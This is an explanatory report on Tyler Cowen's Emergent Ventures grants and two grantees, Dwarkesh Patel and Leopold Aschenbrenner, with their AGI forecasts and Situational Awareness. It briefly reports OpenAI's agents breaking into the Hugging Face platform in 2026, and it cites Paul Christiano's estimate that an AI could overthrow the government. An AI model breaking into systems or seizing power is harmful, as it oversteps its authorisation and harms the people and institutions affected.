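# Emergent Ventures grantees who became prominent in the AI debate

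## How Emergent Ventures chooses people, and what would make a grant prescient

Emergent Ventures is a grant and fellowship programme that the economist Tyler Cowen has run since 2018 at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. It funds individuals, many of them young and little known, for projects in almost any field. Cowen announces the winners in numbered cohorts on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he founded with Alex Tabarrok in 2003. An unofficial directory, Emergent Atlas' *The full atlas*, lists 1,082 grantees up to the 53rd cohort in 2026. A few of the people he funded early, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and the essayist and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, later shaped public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI).

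Emergent Ventures has always rested on a claim about Cowen's judgment. In Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (2018), the post that opened the programme to applicants, he invited readers to think of it as a bet on that judgment. When *TIME* magazine put him on its first list of philanthropists in 2025, however, he wrote that the grant winners "deserve the real credit" (George Mason University, 2025).

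### From application to announcement

Cowen designed the procedure, in which one person decides, in reaction to large foundations. In *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*, he complained that they favour work that already has backing, let too many people veto a proposal, and avoid small grants because every application costs a fixed amount to process. Junior staff gain little by sending unusual proposals to their superiors, so mostly safe ones reach the top.

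Applicants write at most 1,500 words. The form includes what Cowen calls a trick question, which asks for a mainstream view that the applicant absolutely agrees with. Cowen reads every proposal and sometimes asks follow-up questions. At first he read the proposals on paper, and in the Mercatus Center's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far* he described piles of printed applications at his home. He explained in a questionnaire on the American Economic Association's website that he sends many but not all proposals for advice to reviewers who know a technical field better than he does. He makes the decisions himself, except in India and Africa, where he has handed them to two other people.

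Cowen told a Hoover Institution podcast that most applicants hear back within two weeks, and very often within two days. Winners receive the money and must write a report of one or two pages about a year later. Rejected applicants get no feedback, though they may apply again.

Cowen announces grants in public notices that he writes himself, usually a line or two long. In Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures grant recipients, the first cohort*, he warned that the descriptions were "mine alone" and that readers should not take them as the applicants' intentions. Some notices are specific. One grant in that batch supported doctoral work on RNA-based memory, and Cowen added that the research had implications for the design of AI. Other notices are too brief to be clear, such as one in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* (2025) that gives the purpose as "general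 career support/AI/o1", where "o1" could mean the American visa for people of exceptional talent or the OpenAI model.

### The money

The Mercatus Center (2018) launched the programme with $1 million from technology investor Peter Thiel's foundation. The foundation's president, Blake Masters, argued that academics avoid risk to keep their peers' esteem and venture capitalists avoid it to secure their profits, which left a gap in funding for unproven ideas. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019) reported that Cowen had raised more than $4.25 million by May 2019 and that the median grant was between $10,000 and $25,000.

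Two years later, George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021) gave a much larger total of $60 million raised and reported more than 200 funded projects. It did not specify whether the $60 million included Fast Grants, the emergency fund for Covid-19 research that Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, started in 2020.

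The $60 million almost certainly included Fast Grants. The Mercatus Center's *New Emergent Ventures Vertical Supports Talent Identification Projects* describes Fast Grants as a branch of Emergent Ventures that awarded over $50 million, and Stiffman (2023) reported that its founders had raised more than $50 million. Spread over 200 ordinary projects, $60 million would come to $300,000 each, twelve times the top of the median range that Cowen gave in 2019. Subtracting $50 million for Fast Grants leaves about $50,000 a project, which is a believable average if a few awards were large. This estimate is rough because the $50 million figures date from 2023, but the ordinary grants of those years probably totaled closer to $10 million than $60 million.

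People at the trading firm Jane Street also gave over $20 million to Emergent Ventures and its Indian branch, and a separate sum to Fast Grants, according to a Cowen post quoted in George Mason University's *Emergent Ventures thanks Jane Street for its generous support*.

### What Cowen looks for

In 2022 Cowen and the venture capitalist Daniel Gross published *Talent*, a book on finding gifted people. Dwarkesh Patel, himself a grantee, interviewed Cowen about it that year in *Tyler Cowen*. Cowen said that humility makes him suspicious, because he expects most people who will make something of themselves to be arrogant. A twenty-year-old who dresses formally without needing to strikes him as too conformist. He asks some applicants directly why they want a grant from him, and he turns down talented people who cannot give a credible answer.

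The application tests writing above all, partly because writing is what Cowen can judge. He told Patel that he regards writing as a form of thinking, and that public intellectuals are among the people he wants to support. The imagined applicants in his founding post had already included a "budding public intellectual" with a growing social media presence. When Patel asked whether he could have recognised a great novelist who was still running a bar, Cowen put his chances very low, because novelists often bloom late and show few early signs. He thinks early blog posts do reveal talent in non-fiction writers. If he is right, the programme should do better with essayists than with novelists, and most commentary on AI comes from essayists, interviewers and researchers who write.

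Cowen and Daniel Gross discussed other traits in *Shruti Rajagopalan Talks Talent with Daniel Gross and Tyler*, a June 2022 panel on Conversations with Tyler. Before mentoring someone, Cowen would want to know whether the person was as curious as he is, since he doubts anyone can fake curiosity. He also values energy, which he suspects is largely inborn. He described his own strength as obsessiveness, having practised the same thing every day for 46 years without asking where he ranks. When George Mason hires economists, he looks for people who believe something strongly. Gross said working with Cowen had taught him to put more weight on energy and industriousness and less on raw intellect.

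Cowen calls talent spotting an art, and he pointed out to Patel that venture capitalists do not pick winners at an impressive rate, even though they are clever and have a great deal at stake. He was also describing his own method while promoting a book about it, so his descriptions are weak evidence of why he made any particular decision. The traits he describes have no special connection with AI and would suit a future newspaper editor just as well.

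That generality explains the grants for "general career support". A project grant funds a plan, and a year later anyone can check whether the database exists or the school has opened. General career support funds whatever the person ends up doing, so the grant can succeed even if the original plan fails, perhaps in a field that neither side had in mind. Cowen allowed for this in the founding post, where he offered very small grants if they "might change the trajectory of your life".

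In April 2022 Cowen used a gift from the philanthropy Schmidt Futures to add a separate fund for AI researchers and talent in emerging economies, with or without credentials. He announced the gift in Marginal Revolution's *AI for Emergent Ventures* (2022). Applicants had to explain how their project related to AI, so Cowen and the donor were betting on a field as well as on people, whereas general career support requires no view about AI.

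### AGI, scaling and prominence

Two terms are central to much of the argument about AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on examples, and scaling means improving models by using more computing power and data in training while keeping roughly the same method. Someone who expects scaling to produce AGI within a few years will usually see urgent questions about safety, jobs, investment and national power, while someone who thinks the method is missing something necessary will expect AGI to take longer.

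A grantee counts as prominent in the AI debate if researchers, officials, investors or major media cite the grantee's work or respond to it, whether or not the grantee is right. Hostile responses count, since an essay that experts attack has entered the debate. A large following is not enough, and neither is a job at an AI company or a start-up that sells AI software.

### Four tests

A grant is prescient if it meets four conditions: Cowen picked the person before others noticed them, his stated reason matched what later mattered, his picks succeeded at a higher rate than such a pool of applicants would have produced anyway, and the grant changed the person's career. The word means little when people apply it to any bet that succeeded.

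Cowen has an economic explanation for why talent goes unnoticed. He told the 2022 panel that whoever first spotted Elon Musk has basically no share in Musk's riches, so people put too little effort into finding and improving others. He also turned down some smart proposals because their fields already had plenty of capital, which should push him towards people other funders had missed. To check whether a grant came early, one can compare the date of the cohort notice with the dates of the grantee's first large audience, important job or major backer. Cowen gets recommendations nearly every day, usually from earlier winners, so somebody has often noticed the grantee before he does. A grant can still count as early if nobody with money or a wide audience had noticed them.

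The stated reason for a grant is hard to test because the notices are so short. If Cowen names a subject, later events can show whether he was right about it. If he writes "general career support", he is right whenever the person succeeds at anything, so the grant can show that he judged the person well but not that he anticipated the rise of AI.

The hit rate is the share of all grantees in a period who later became prominent in the AI debate. Cowen expected most of the projects he funded to fail, so a long list of forgotten grantees doesn't embarrass him. Luck makes the successes hard to judge, because anyone who backs a thousand ambitious people will probably end up with a few well-known names, and admirers remember those. The economist Arnold Kling wrote in *Emergent Ventures* that he almost spilled his orange juice when he heard Cowen name talent spotting as his comparative advantage,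 because so many people believe the same of themselves.

The natural comparison is with the applicants Cowen rejected. If five in a thousand winners become prominent, and so do five in a thousand similar rejected applicants, his choices added nothing. Cowen thinks the gap between the two groups is wide. He told Patel that the marginal reject is "not good" and that applications fall into two distinct groups with few agonising cases between them. But he was judging his own decisions, and he added that he might be wrong. Even if winners do better, the reason could be that he chose well or that the money and contacts helped them.

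The pool also matters. In the same conversation, Patel remarked on how many winners were interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that worried about AGI early. Cowen replied that the movement was having its moment, and that young people were also putting their energy into technology start-ups and the rationality community, an overlapping network of people who prize careful reasoning. His first cohort had included a travel grant for an 18-year-old to meet members of that community in San Francisco. People from these circles were more likely than most to end up arguing about AI in public, whoever funded them, so a fair baseline has to be higher than the rate for talented young people in general.

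Whether a grant changed a career depends on what would probably have happened without it. Cowen concedes that for many proposals the money itself does not matter. Leonard Bogdonoff, a machine-learning specialist who received $10,000 in the first cohort for a database of street art, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the sum was not "make-or-break" and that he cared more about access to the people around Cowen. The announcement can also help, because Cowen's approval has become a credential. Many grantees have told Cowen that he made a big difference, and he believes they are sincere, but on the 2022 panel he doubted that they could know. Shruti Rajagopalan, who runs the Indian branch, thought someone else would have funded her winners or believed in them anyway.

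An invented case shows how a grant can pass one test and fail another. Hanna is 20 and writes a blog about housing for 150 readers. Cowen gives her $15,000 in 2019 to write about zoning. Four years later she publishes an essay on how governments should inspect AI models, which ministers quote and researchers dispute. The grant passes on timing, because nobody with money or an audience had heard of her when Cowen made it. It fails on the reason, because he funded her to write about zoning. If he had written "general career support" instead, the grant would not have failed this test, but only because he would have predicted less. If Hanna had savings and had already booked her move to the city where she met her first AI researcher, the grant changed little. If she could not have moved without the $15,000, it changed a great deal, though Cowen's reason was still wrong. In either case, her success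 alone can't establish his hit rate, which depends on what became of everyone else he funded and the people he turned away.

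## Dwarkesh Patel: a grant for podcasting and the interviews that followed

In April 2022 Cowen listed Dwarkesh Patel, then living in Austin, Texas, in the Marginal Revolution post *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort*. He said the grant was for "podcasting and general career support" and did not mention AI. Four other entries do mention it, including one for Marius Hobbhahn's work on AI safety, and Cowen opened his separate fund for AI researchers the same month. He was therefore probably backing Patel as an interviewer, whatever the subject.

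Patel's show was then called The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century Birmingham club of industrialists and natural philosophers. He had started it in May 2020 as a student at the University of Texas, and he often recorded in his bedroom, according to *Between Hype and History*, American Affairs' review of his later book. In *The Lunar Society*, Patel listed 18 episodes up to October 2021. The guests included the George Mason economists Bryan Caplan, Robin Hanson and Alex Tabarrok, the social scientist Charles Murray, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had taught Patel. AI was mostly a side topic, as in a discussion of whether machines could take over programming.

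Cowen was the fourth guest on Patel's podcast, in July 2020, and they talked about how to identify talent. He had therefore seen Patel at work 21 months before he announced the grant.

Patel had other early backers. In his 2024 post *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, he recalled that when he finished university, the entrepreneur Anil Varanasi was one of his few hundred listeners. Varanasi asked what six months of full-time podcasting would cost. Patel, who was living with his parents, said $10,000 and thought the figure high. A month later Effective Ideas, which supported blogs on effective altruism, gave him another small grant. Patel thanked both in the post but did not mention Emergent Ventures.

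That omission makes it hard to argue that the podcast depended on Cowen's grant, though it doesn't prove that the grant was useless. Patel also credited Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, whose praise for a blog post persuaded Patel to put off quitting for a couple of months. For two years, he wrote, he was always two months away from giving up the show to start a company. Varanasi once told him, half joking, that the $10,000 was among the biggest regrets of his life, because it had kept Patel on a tiny podcast.

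### The turn to AI

American Affairs recounts that within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Patel had published interviews with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity; and the investors Marc Andreessen and Nat Friedman. The show, which Patel renamed the Dwarkesh Podcast, still covers history and economics, but AI became its main subject. He told TIME (*Dwarkesh Patel*, 2024) that no other topic was as multidisciplinary, because it means imagining a society with different kinds of beings in it.

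In 2024 Patel was averaging one interview every two weeks because he spent about that long preparing for each guest. He chose guests by whether preparing would teach him a lot, and three friends tutored him in economics, computer hardware and physics. He believes writing also helps, and that his AI interviews became far better after he wrote an essay on scaling. He doesn't like to stop to explain terms to the audience. After recording with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers, he warned them that the episode might be too technical for most people. It went viral and drew more listeners than his two previous episodes, both with famous chief executives. His June 2024 interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another grantee, also drew more listeners than some of those with chief executives.

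Guests get hours to develop an argument, and Patel publishes transcripts for others to quote and dispute. American Affairs attributes the guests' candour to his technical knowledge and his avoidance of controversies in the news. Some guests come to announce a position. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen and gave a one-in-three chance that an AI would be able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. He called on AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models from theft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises many of Patel's episodes, wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that this one, more than usual, gave the guest a chance to deliver an urgent message.

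### Cowen's bottlenecks

Cowen used the podcast to argue against a view many of Patel's guests hold. In his fourth conversation with Cowen, recorded at a conference in 2024 and released in January 2025, Patel asked why AI would not push economic growth above 20% a year.

Cowen first pointed to government, health care, education and non-profit organisations, which by his rough count make up about half of the American economy. He expected them to take perhaps 30 years to use AI well or be replaced by something that does, so even very fast growth in the other half would raise overall growth only modestly. Patel objected that AI could supply every barbershop and restaurant with a thousand times as many workers, so nothing would have to stay scarce. Cowen replied that when one input becomes abundant, the others limit output more, and each further unit of the abundant one is worth less. He pointed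 out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, even though the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

Patel then cited China, which had grown by 10% a year for decades, as evidence that bottlenecks can give way. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 per person, and that growth during the Industrial Revolution was only about 1.5% a year. When Patel asked him to name the bottlenecks, Cowen said "Humans" and pointed at the audience. He expected people to resist once AI changed the world they had prepared their children for, and clinical trials and regulators to remain slow.

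Cowen estimated that AI would raise annual growth by about half a percentage point. After 35 years, the economy would be nearly a fifth larger than without AI. By comparison, an economy growing 20% a year doubles in under four years. Cowen said the smaller effect would still transform the world in the long run, but that seems overstated for a gain of a fifth unless it also includes benefits that economic statistics miss.

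The two men disagree about what AI adds. Cowen's argument is strong if AI adds only intelligence, because laws, energy and public consent would remain scarce. But if AI can do nearly everything a worker does, including building power stations and filling in regulators' forms, it would relieve many of the shortages he lists, though not public opposition. Cowen also said he had become more optimistic about AI. Patel recalled Cowen's attitude nine months earlier as roughly "Eh", but Cowen said he had already been "pretty bullish" then.

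### Learning on the job

Five months later, Patel himself argued that AI's economic effects would take longer than many researchers thought. He attributed the delay to the models' shortcomings rather than to the institutions around them.

The argument grew out of a second interview with Douglas and Bricken, by then researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Bricken said that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI research stalled, because the work is valuable and examples of it are easy to collect for training. Patel (2025) disagreed in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped.

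Patel drew on more than a hundred hours he had spent trying to get large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He found that they did the work passably but never got better at it. His human editors improve because they notice small mistakes and learn what his audience likes. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. The models lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement through experience on the job. Patel argued that longer written instructions can't replace it, just as a beginner couldn't learn the saxophone from notes on the last pupil's mistakes.

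Douglas and Bricken also expected that by the end of 2026 an AI agent could do someone's taxes, including searching emails, chasing receipts and filing the form. Patel doubted this for three reasons. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each training attempt takes a lot of compute. No collection of recorded computer use is as large as the internet's stock of text. And even ideas that look simple in hindsight take years to get working. OpenAI, for example, took two years to get from GPT-4 to its first reasoning model, o1.

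Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the second ability to matter enormously because copies of a model could pool what each had learned. He also thought the yearly chance of reaching AGI would fall after 2030, when companies could no longer keep multiplying the computing power they use in training. His July 2025 estimate on the Limitless Podcast, a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, is consistent with these forecasts.

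Other researchers came to similar conclusions on his show. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that useful agents would take a decade. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy*, noted that by "agents" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, a more demanding definition than Willison's own. Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August that the company had some evidence to the contrary.

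By December Patel had turned the point into a dilemma. AI companies were paying suppliers to build environments where models practice browsing the web or using spreadsheets. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. His argument leaves out the possibility that practiced skills, including AI research, could help produce models that do learn on the job. He expected early versions of continual learning in 2026 and a human-level version five to ten years after that.

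### The objections and the revision

Two comments on the June essay have held up well. One commenter, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed with most of Patel's essay but expected continual learning by the end of 2028. He argued that AI would first become superhuman at coding and then speed up AI research, so a breakthrough that seemed likely in 2032 could arrive years sooner. The other, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. He wrote that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

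In November 2026 Patel adopted much the same argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and match the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond any human expert, was at least most of a decade away.

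AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Models had gone from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, through persistence and by connecting ideas from many neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI still shows little sign of asking deep questions. Patel answered that AI companies need methods that work far more than they need new theory, so the same skills should go further in AI research than in mathematics. He also cited METR, an independent evaluation group, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that AI speeds up research now, but weaker evidence that the gains will compound to superintelligence.

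Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Cindy Wu, had argued that defining a good measure of success is most of the work of building AGI. Patel pointed to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are sensible measures of general ability, but they don't measure the quality of a video edit. Patel conceded that a current model, GPT-6, could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not be his video editor. He still held his 2025 view of what was wrong with the models, but he no longer assumed that people would have to find the solution at the usual speed.

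His new date is only a few years earlier than the old one, and the bets on 2028 and 2032 are still open. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the many people who shortened their forecasts that month were moving in the right direction, but that they should have done so earlier and some were now overreacting. Patel soon hosted a debate on the question, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He reported that the researcher Ege Erdil gave AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, and that Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

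None of this refutes Cowen's forecast, which was about things like clinical trials and university committees. Faster research inside AI companies doesn't shorten the trials or persuade the committees.

### Reach and criticism

In September 2024 TIME put Patel on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI and called his podcast vital listening for those working on the technology. By then he had hundreds of thousands of listeners. In October 2025 Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Patrick Collison's company, published *The Scaling Era*, a book by Patel and Gavin Leech built from excerpts of Patel's interviews. By December 2026 the show had over 1.4 million subscribers on YouTube, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*.

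The long replies to his essays are better evidence of his influence than his subscriber count, because they come from researchers who changed or defended their own forecasts in response. His influence on officials is less clear, and American Affairs found little in the book for policymakers.

The same reviewer called the book "a community talking to itself". The book leaves out Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two well-known sceptics of the current approach to AI, though it includes another sceptic, François Chollet. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Kyle Paoletta complained of Patel's "wide-eyed wonder". He wrote that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Patel cared more about the technical details than about the legal questions and the public alarm, and compared the agents' coordination to Philip II of Macedon assembling his army.

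Sponsorship is a further worry. American Affairs credits Patel with independence because he has never worked for an AI company, but AI companies advertise on his show. Google promoted its AI tools in the 2025 episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, and Elon Musk's xAI sponsored *Noam Brown*, a 2026 interview with an OpenAI researcher. Jane Street, the trading firm whose staff helped to fund Emergent Ventures, is a regular sponsor, and Cowen volunteered to speak for it during the January 2025 episode. Patel says he turns down most potential sponsors and accepts only companies he thinks are great. That protects listeners from bad products but does little to ensure that he asks hard questions of companies he already admires.

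His defenders say guests think aloud because he is friendly and well prepared. Core Memory's *Dwarkesh Patel Wants People to Learn Things* praises him for refusing to simplify. He is not always gentle. In 2026 Patel spent more than half an hour of an interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on whether American firms should sell AI chips to China. One listener wrote to the Dwarkesh Podcast that the questions were hard-hitting but the argument went in circles, and that Patel should have restated Huang's position and made him accept its consequences. Patel presses hardest on whether claims about technology or economics are true, so listeners will learn less from him about how AI companies treat the public.

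## Leopold Aschenbrenner: from a paper on growth and risk to Situational Awareness

Cowen had been a guest on Patel's podcast before he funded it, but he found Leopold Aschenbrenner through a paper. In September 2019, he posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution under the title *Existential risk and growth*, called the paper brilliant and passed on a rumour that its author was about 17. He had no way to reach Aschenbrenner, so he asked readers who knew him to put them in touch.

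That month Cowen also announced a special Emergent Ventures fund for research on the causes of economic, scientific and social progress in Marginal Revolution's *Special Emergent Ventures tranche to study the nature and causes of progress* (2019). Two months later, his post *Progress Studies tranche of Emergent Ventures* (2019) listed Aschenbrenner among the winners as a "17 year old economics prodigy". The grant was for a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area and general career development. Cowen did not state the amount.

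Aschenbrenner was then a student at Columbia University, which he had entered at 15, and did not have a large audience. The notice linked to his paper, whose abstract lists powerful AI among possible catastrophes, along with nuclear war and extreme climate change. Cowen therefore knew he was funding a young economist who took the dangers of AI seriously, but as one danger among several.

### A model of growth and catastrophe

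The paper asks whether economic growth makes the end of civilisation more or less likely. In Aschenbrenner's model, the chance of such a catastrophe in a given year depends on how much people consume and how much they devote to safety:

yearly risk = k × Cᵃ ÷ Hᵇ

C is consumption, H is the amount of safety the economy produces, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and b measures how strongly safety lowers it. Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.3. When consumption doubles, the yearly risk rises by about 7% if safety also doubles, but falls by about 13% if safety quadruples. With these values, growth reduces the risk only if safety grows faster than consumption.

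Aschenbrenner thought that economic growth would eventually reduce the risk of catastrophe. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their well-being, while their lives and their future become more worth protecting. They therefore shift workers and scientists towards safety, and the yearly risk first rises and then falls. Humanity may now be in a dangerous period, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but shorten this period, while stagnation could prolong it. According to the abstract, though, catastrophe may be unavoidable if consumption raises risk strongly and research yields less and less.

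In a 2024 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell separated two benefits of faster technological progress. Society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety. The weak point of their result is its assumption that policy is optimal. A company or country in a race bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will spend too little on preventing one. Aschenbrenner's later writing about China describes such a race.

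### From economics to OpenAI

Cowen's advice may have influenced Aschenbrenner more than the grant did. In a passage Cowen reposted on Marginal Revolution, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters*, Aschenbrenner recalled that Cowen had called him one of the best young economists he had ever met and told him to skip graduate school. Aschenbrenner gave this as one of several reasons he left academic economics. Cowen also introduced him to some of the people who debate ideas on Twitter, and Aschenbrenner concluded that he had to move west. This is stronger evidence of Cowen's influence than anything in Patel's account of his own early backers, although Cowen could have given the same advice without a grant.

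Aschenbrenner had not yet turned to AI when he graduated first in his class at 19, in 2021. Soon afterwards, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh*, he told the podcaster that he was confused about his career and would spend the next year on research about the long-term future. Cowen had sent in a question asking whether finishing first was efficient. Aschenbrenner said it probably wasn't, and that he should have spent more of the time on research or blogging.

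According to Fortune's October 2025 profile of him, he found his next job through effective altruism. He worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. One of the team's ideas was to test whether a weak supervisor could control a stronger model.

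By then he disagreed with Cowen about AI. Cowen had argued in March 2023 that nobody could foresee the consequences of AI and that America should press ahead. Aschenbrenner replied the next month that AGI would in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made, and rejected both a permanent lockdown and a free-for-all. In an earlier post he had argued that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, could be worth a lot of money and be the key to beating China.

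OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner says he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety and security for comment, which he described as normal practice at the company. He believes the real reason was a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against foreign theft were "egregiously insufficient". An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed many of his claims about it.

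### Counting orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and discussed it for more than four hours on Patel's podcast. He argued that AGI was likely by 2027 because three trends would continue: more computing power, better algorithms, and what he called "unhobbling", changes that let models use more of their existing abilities. He measured the first two in factors of ten.

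The computing power used to train the largest models had been roughly tripling each year. Aschenbrenner extended that trend to the chip clusters companies would use to train future models.

| Year | Power | Chips (equivalents of Nvidia's H100 from 2024) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 megawatts | 25,000 of the older A100 | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | 100,000 | billions |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 1 million | tens of billions |
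| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 10 million | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 100 million | $1 trillion |

In the essay he estimated that better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing power, added another half an order of magnitude a year. Together the two trends come to one order of magnitude, or a tenfold increase, each year. Over the four years from 2023 to 2027, that would give a model the equivalent of 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of 100. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected scaling to produce another jump of that size by 2027 or 2028.

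The sum measures inputs, and the school ages are only an analogy for the resulting abilities. GPT-4 could write code but failed at tasks that a child finds easy, so nobody could say exactly what abilities another four orders of magnitude would add. Aschenbrenner was also less definite in conversation than the 2027 date suggests. He told Patel that his best guess for true AGI was a ten-gigawatt cluster, which he expected in 2028.

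Patel asked whether anyone could supply so much electricity, since Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told him that energy would hold AI back. Aschenbrenner replied that people in the industry already regarded ten gigawatts as settled. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced a one-gigawatt cluster for 2026, the year Aschenbrenner's table gives for a cluster of that size. Clusters of ten and a hundred gigawatts are still to come, and a hundred-gigawatt cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity.

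Companies also have to earn the money back. Aschenbrenner suggested that a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 300 million subscribers might pay $100 a month for AI, which would bring in $120 billion a year. Patel thought that was a lot to ask. Aschenbrenner answered that the price equaled only a few hours of an office worker's time.

### Unhobbling and the remote worker

Unhobbling means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. In 2024, GPT-4 could reason for a few hundred tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) before it got stuck. Aschenbrenner put human thought at about 100 tokens a minute, so GPT-4 could do the equivalent of about three minutes of human thinking on each problem. A model that could keep going for a few million tokens could do the equivalent of months of thinking.

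Aschenbrenner thought models needed only a few new skills, such as making a plan and noticing mistakes, and could learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Patel doubted this because evolution had taken a long time to produce deliberate reasoning, and because he already saw the shortage of training data that he would stress a year later. Aschenbrenner guessed that models would learn these skills in six months to three years.

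OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 three months later. Aschenbrenner was right about the method, though it arrived slightly sooner than he expected. He had left OpenAI only five months before the release, when the company must already have been developing the model, so he may have drawn on what he had seen there.

He was less successful in predicting how models would learn. He told Patel that a person studying a hard textbook works at a page until they understand it and then remembers it, and he hoped reinforcement learning would let models do the same. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at reasoning, but a year later Patel still complained that they forgot what his editors would have remembered.

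Aschenbrenner expected all this to produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins video calls, takes on a project and revises its drafts after criticism. He also meant this as an answer to Cowen's argument that institutions adopt technology slowly. He accepted that companies would have to reorganise their work to benefit from a model like GPT-4, and called this a very Cowen-like point. But he thought better models would arrive before most companies had done so, and would fit in as easily as a new colleague. His answer addresses the difficulty of installing software, but not the regulators and clinical trials on Cowen's list.

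No such worker exists yet. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That share had doubled since March, but the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, and a company would not keep a new employee who did that. Results varied widely, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

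The 2027 date nevertheless looks more plausible than it did in 2024. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that all its authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They are unusually bold forecasters, but six months earlier none of them had expected it so soon.

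### From AGI to a government project

Aschenbrenner expected AGI to automate AI research. He thought companies could run many millions of copies as researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. The usual objection is that researchers must test their ideas on scarce chips and that good ideas get harder to find, so each additional researcher would help less. OpenAI's figures, like METR's on Anthropic, don't settle whether this objection is right.

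In the rest of the essay, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would decide which countries dominate, and that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. OpenAI disputed his description of its security. The same worry about security was behind the pause that Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, proposed to Patel in 2026.

China's progress supports his argument only in part. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which many people compared to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. R1 showed that China was a serious rival, but DeepSeek had worked with limited funds and under American export controls, which counts against Aschenbrenner's assumption that the country with the largest clusters will win.

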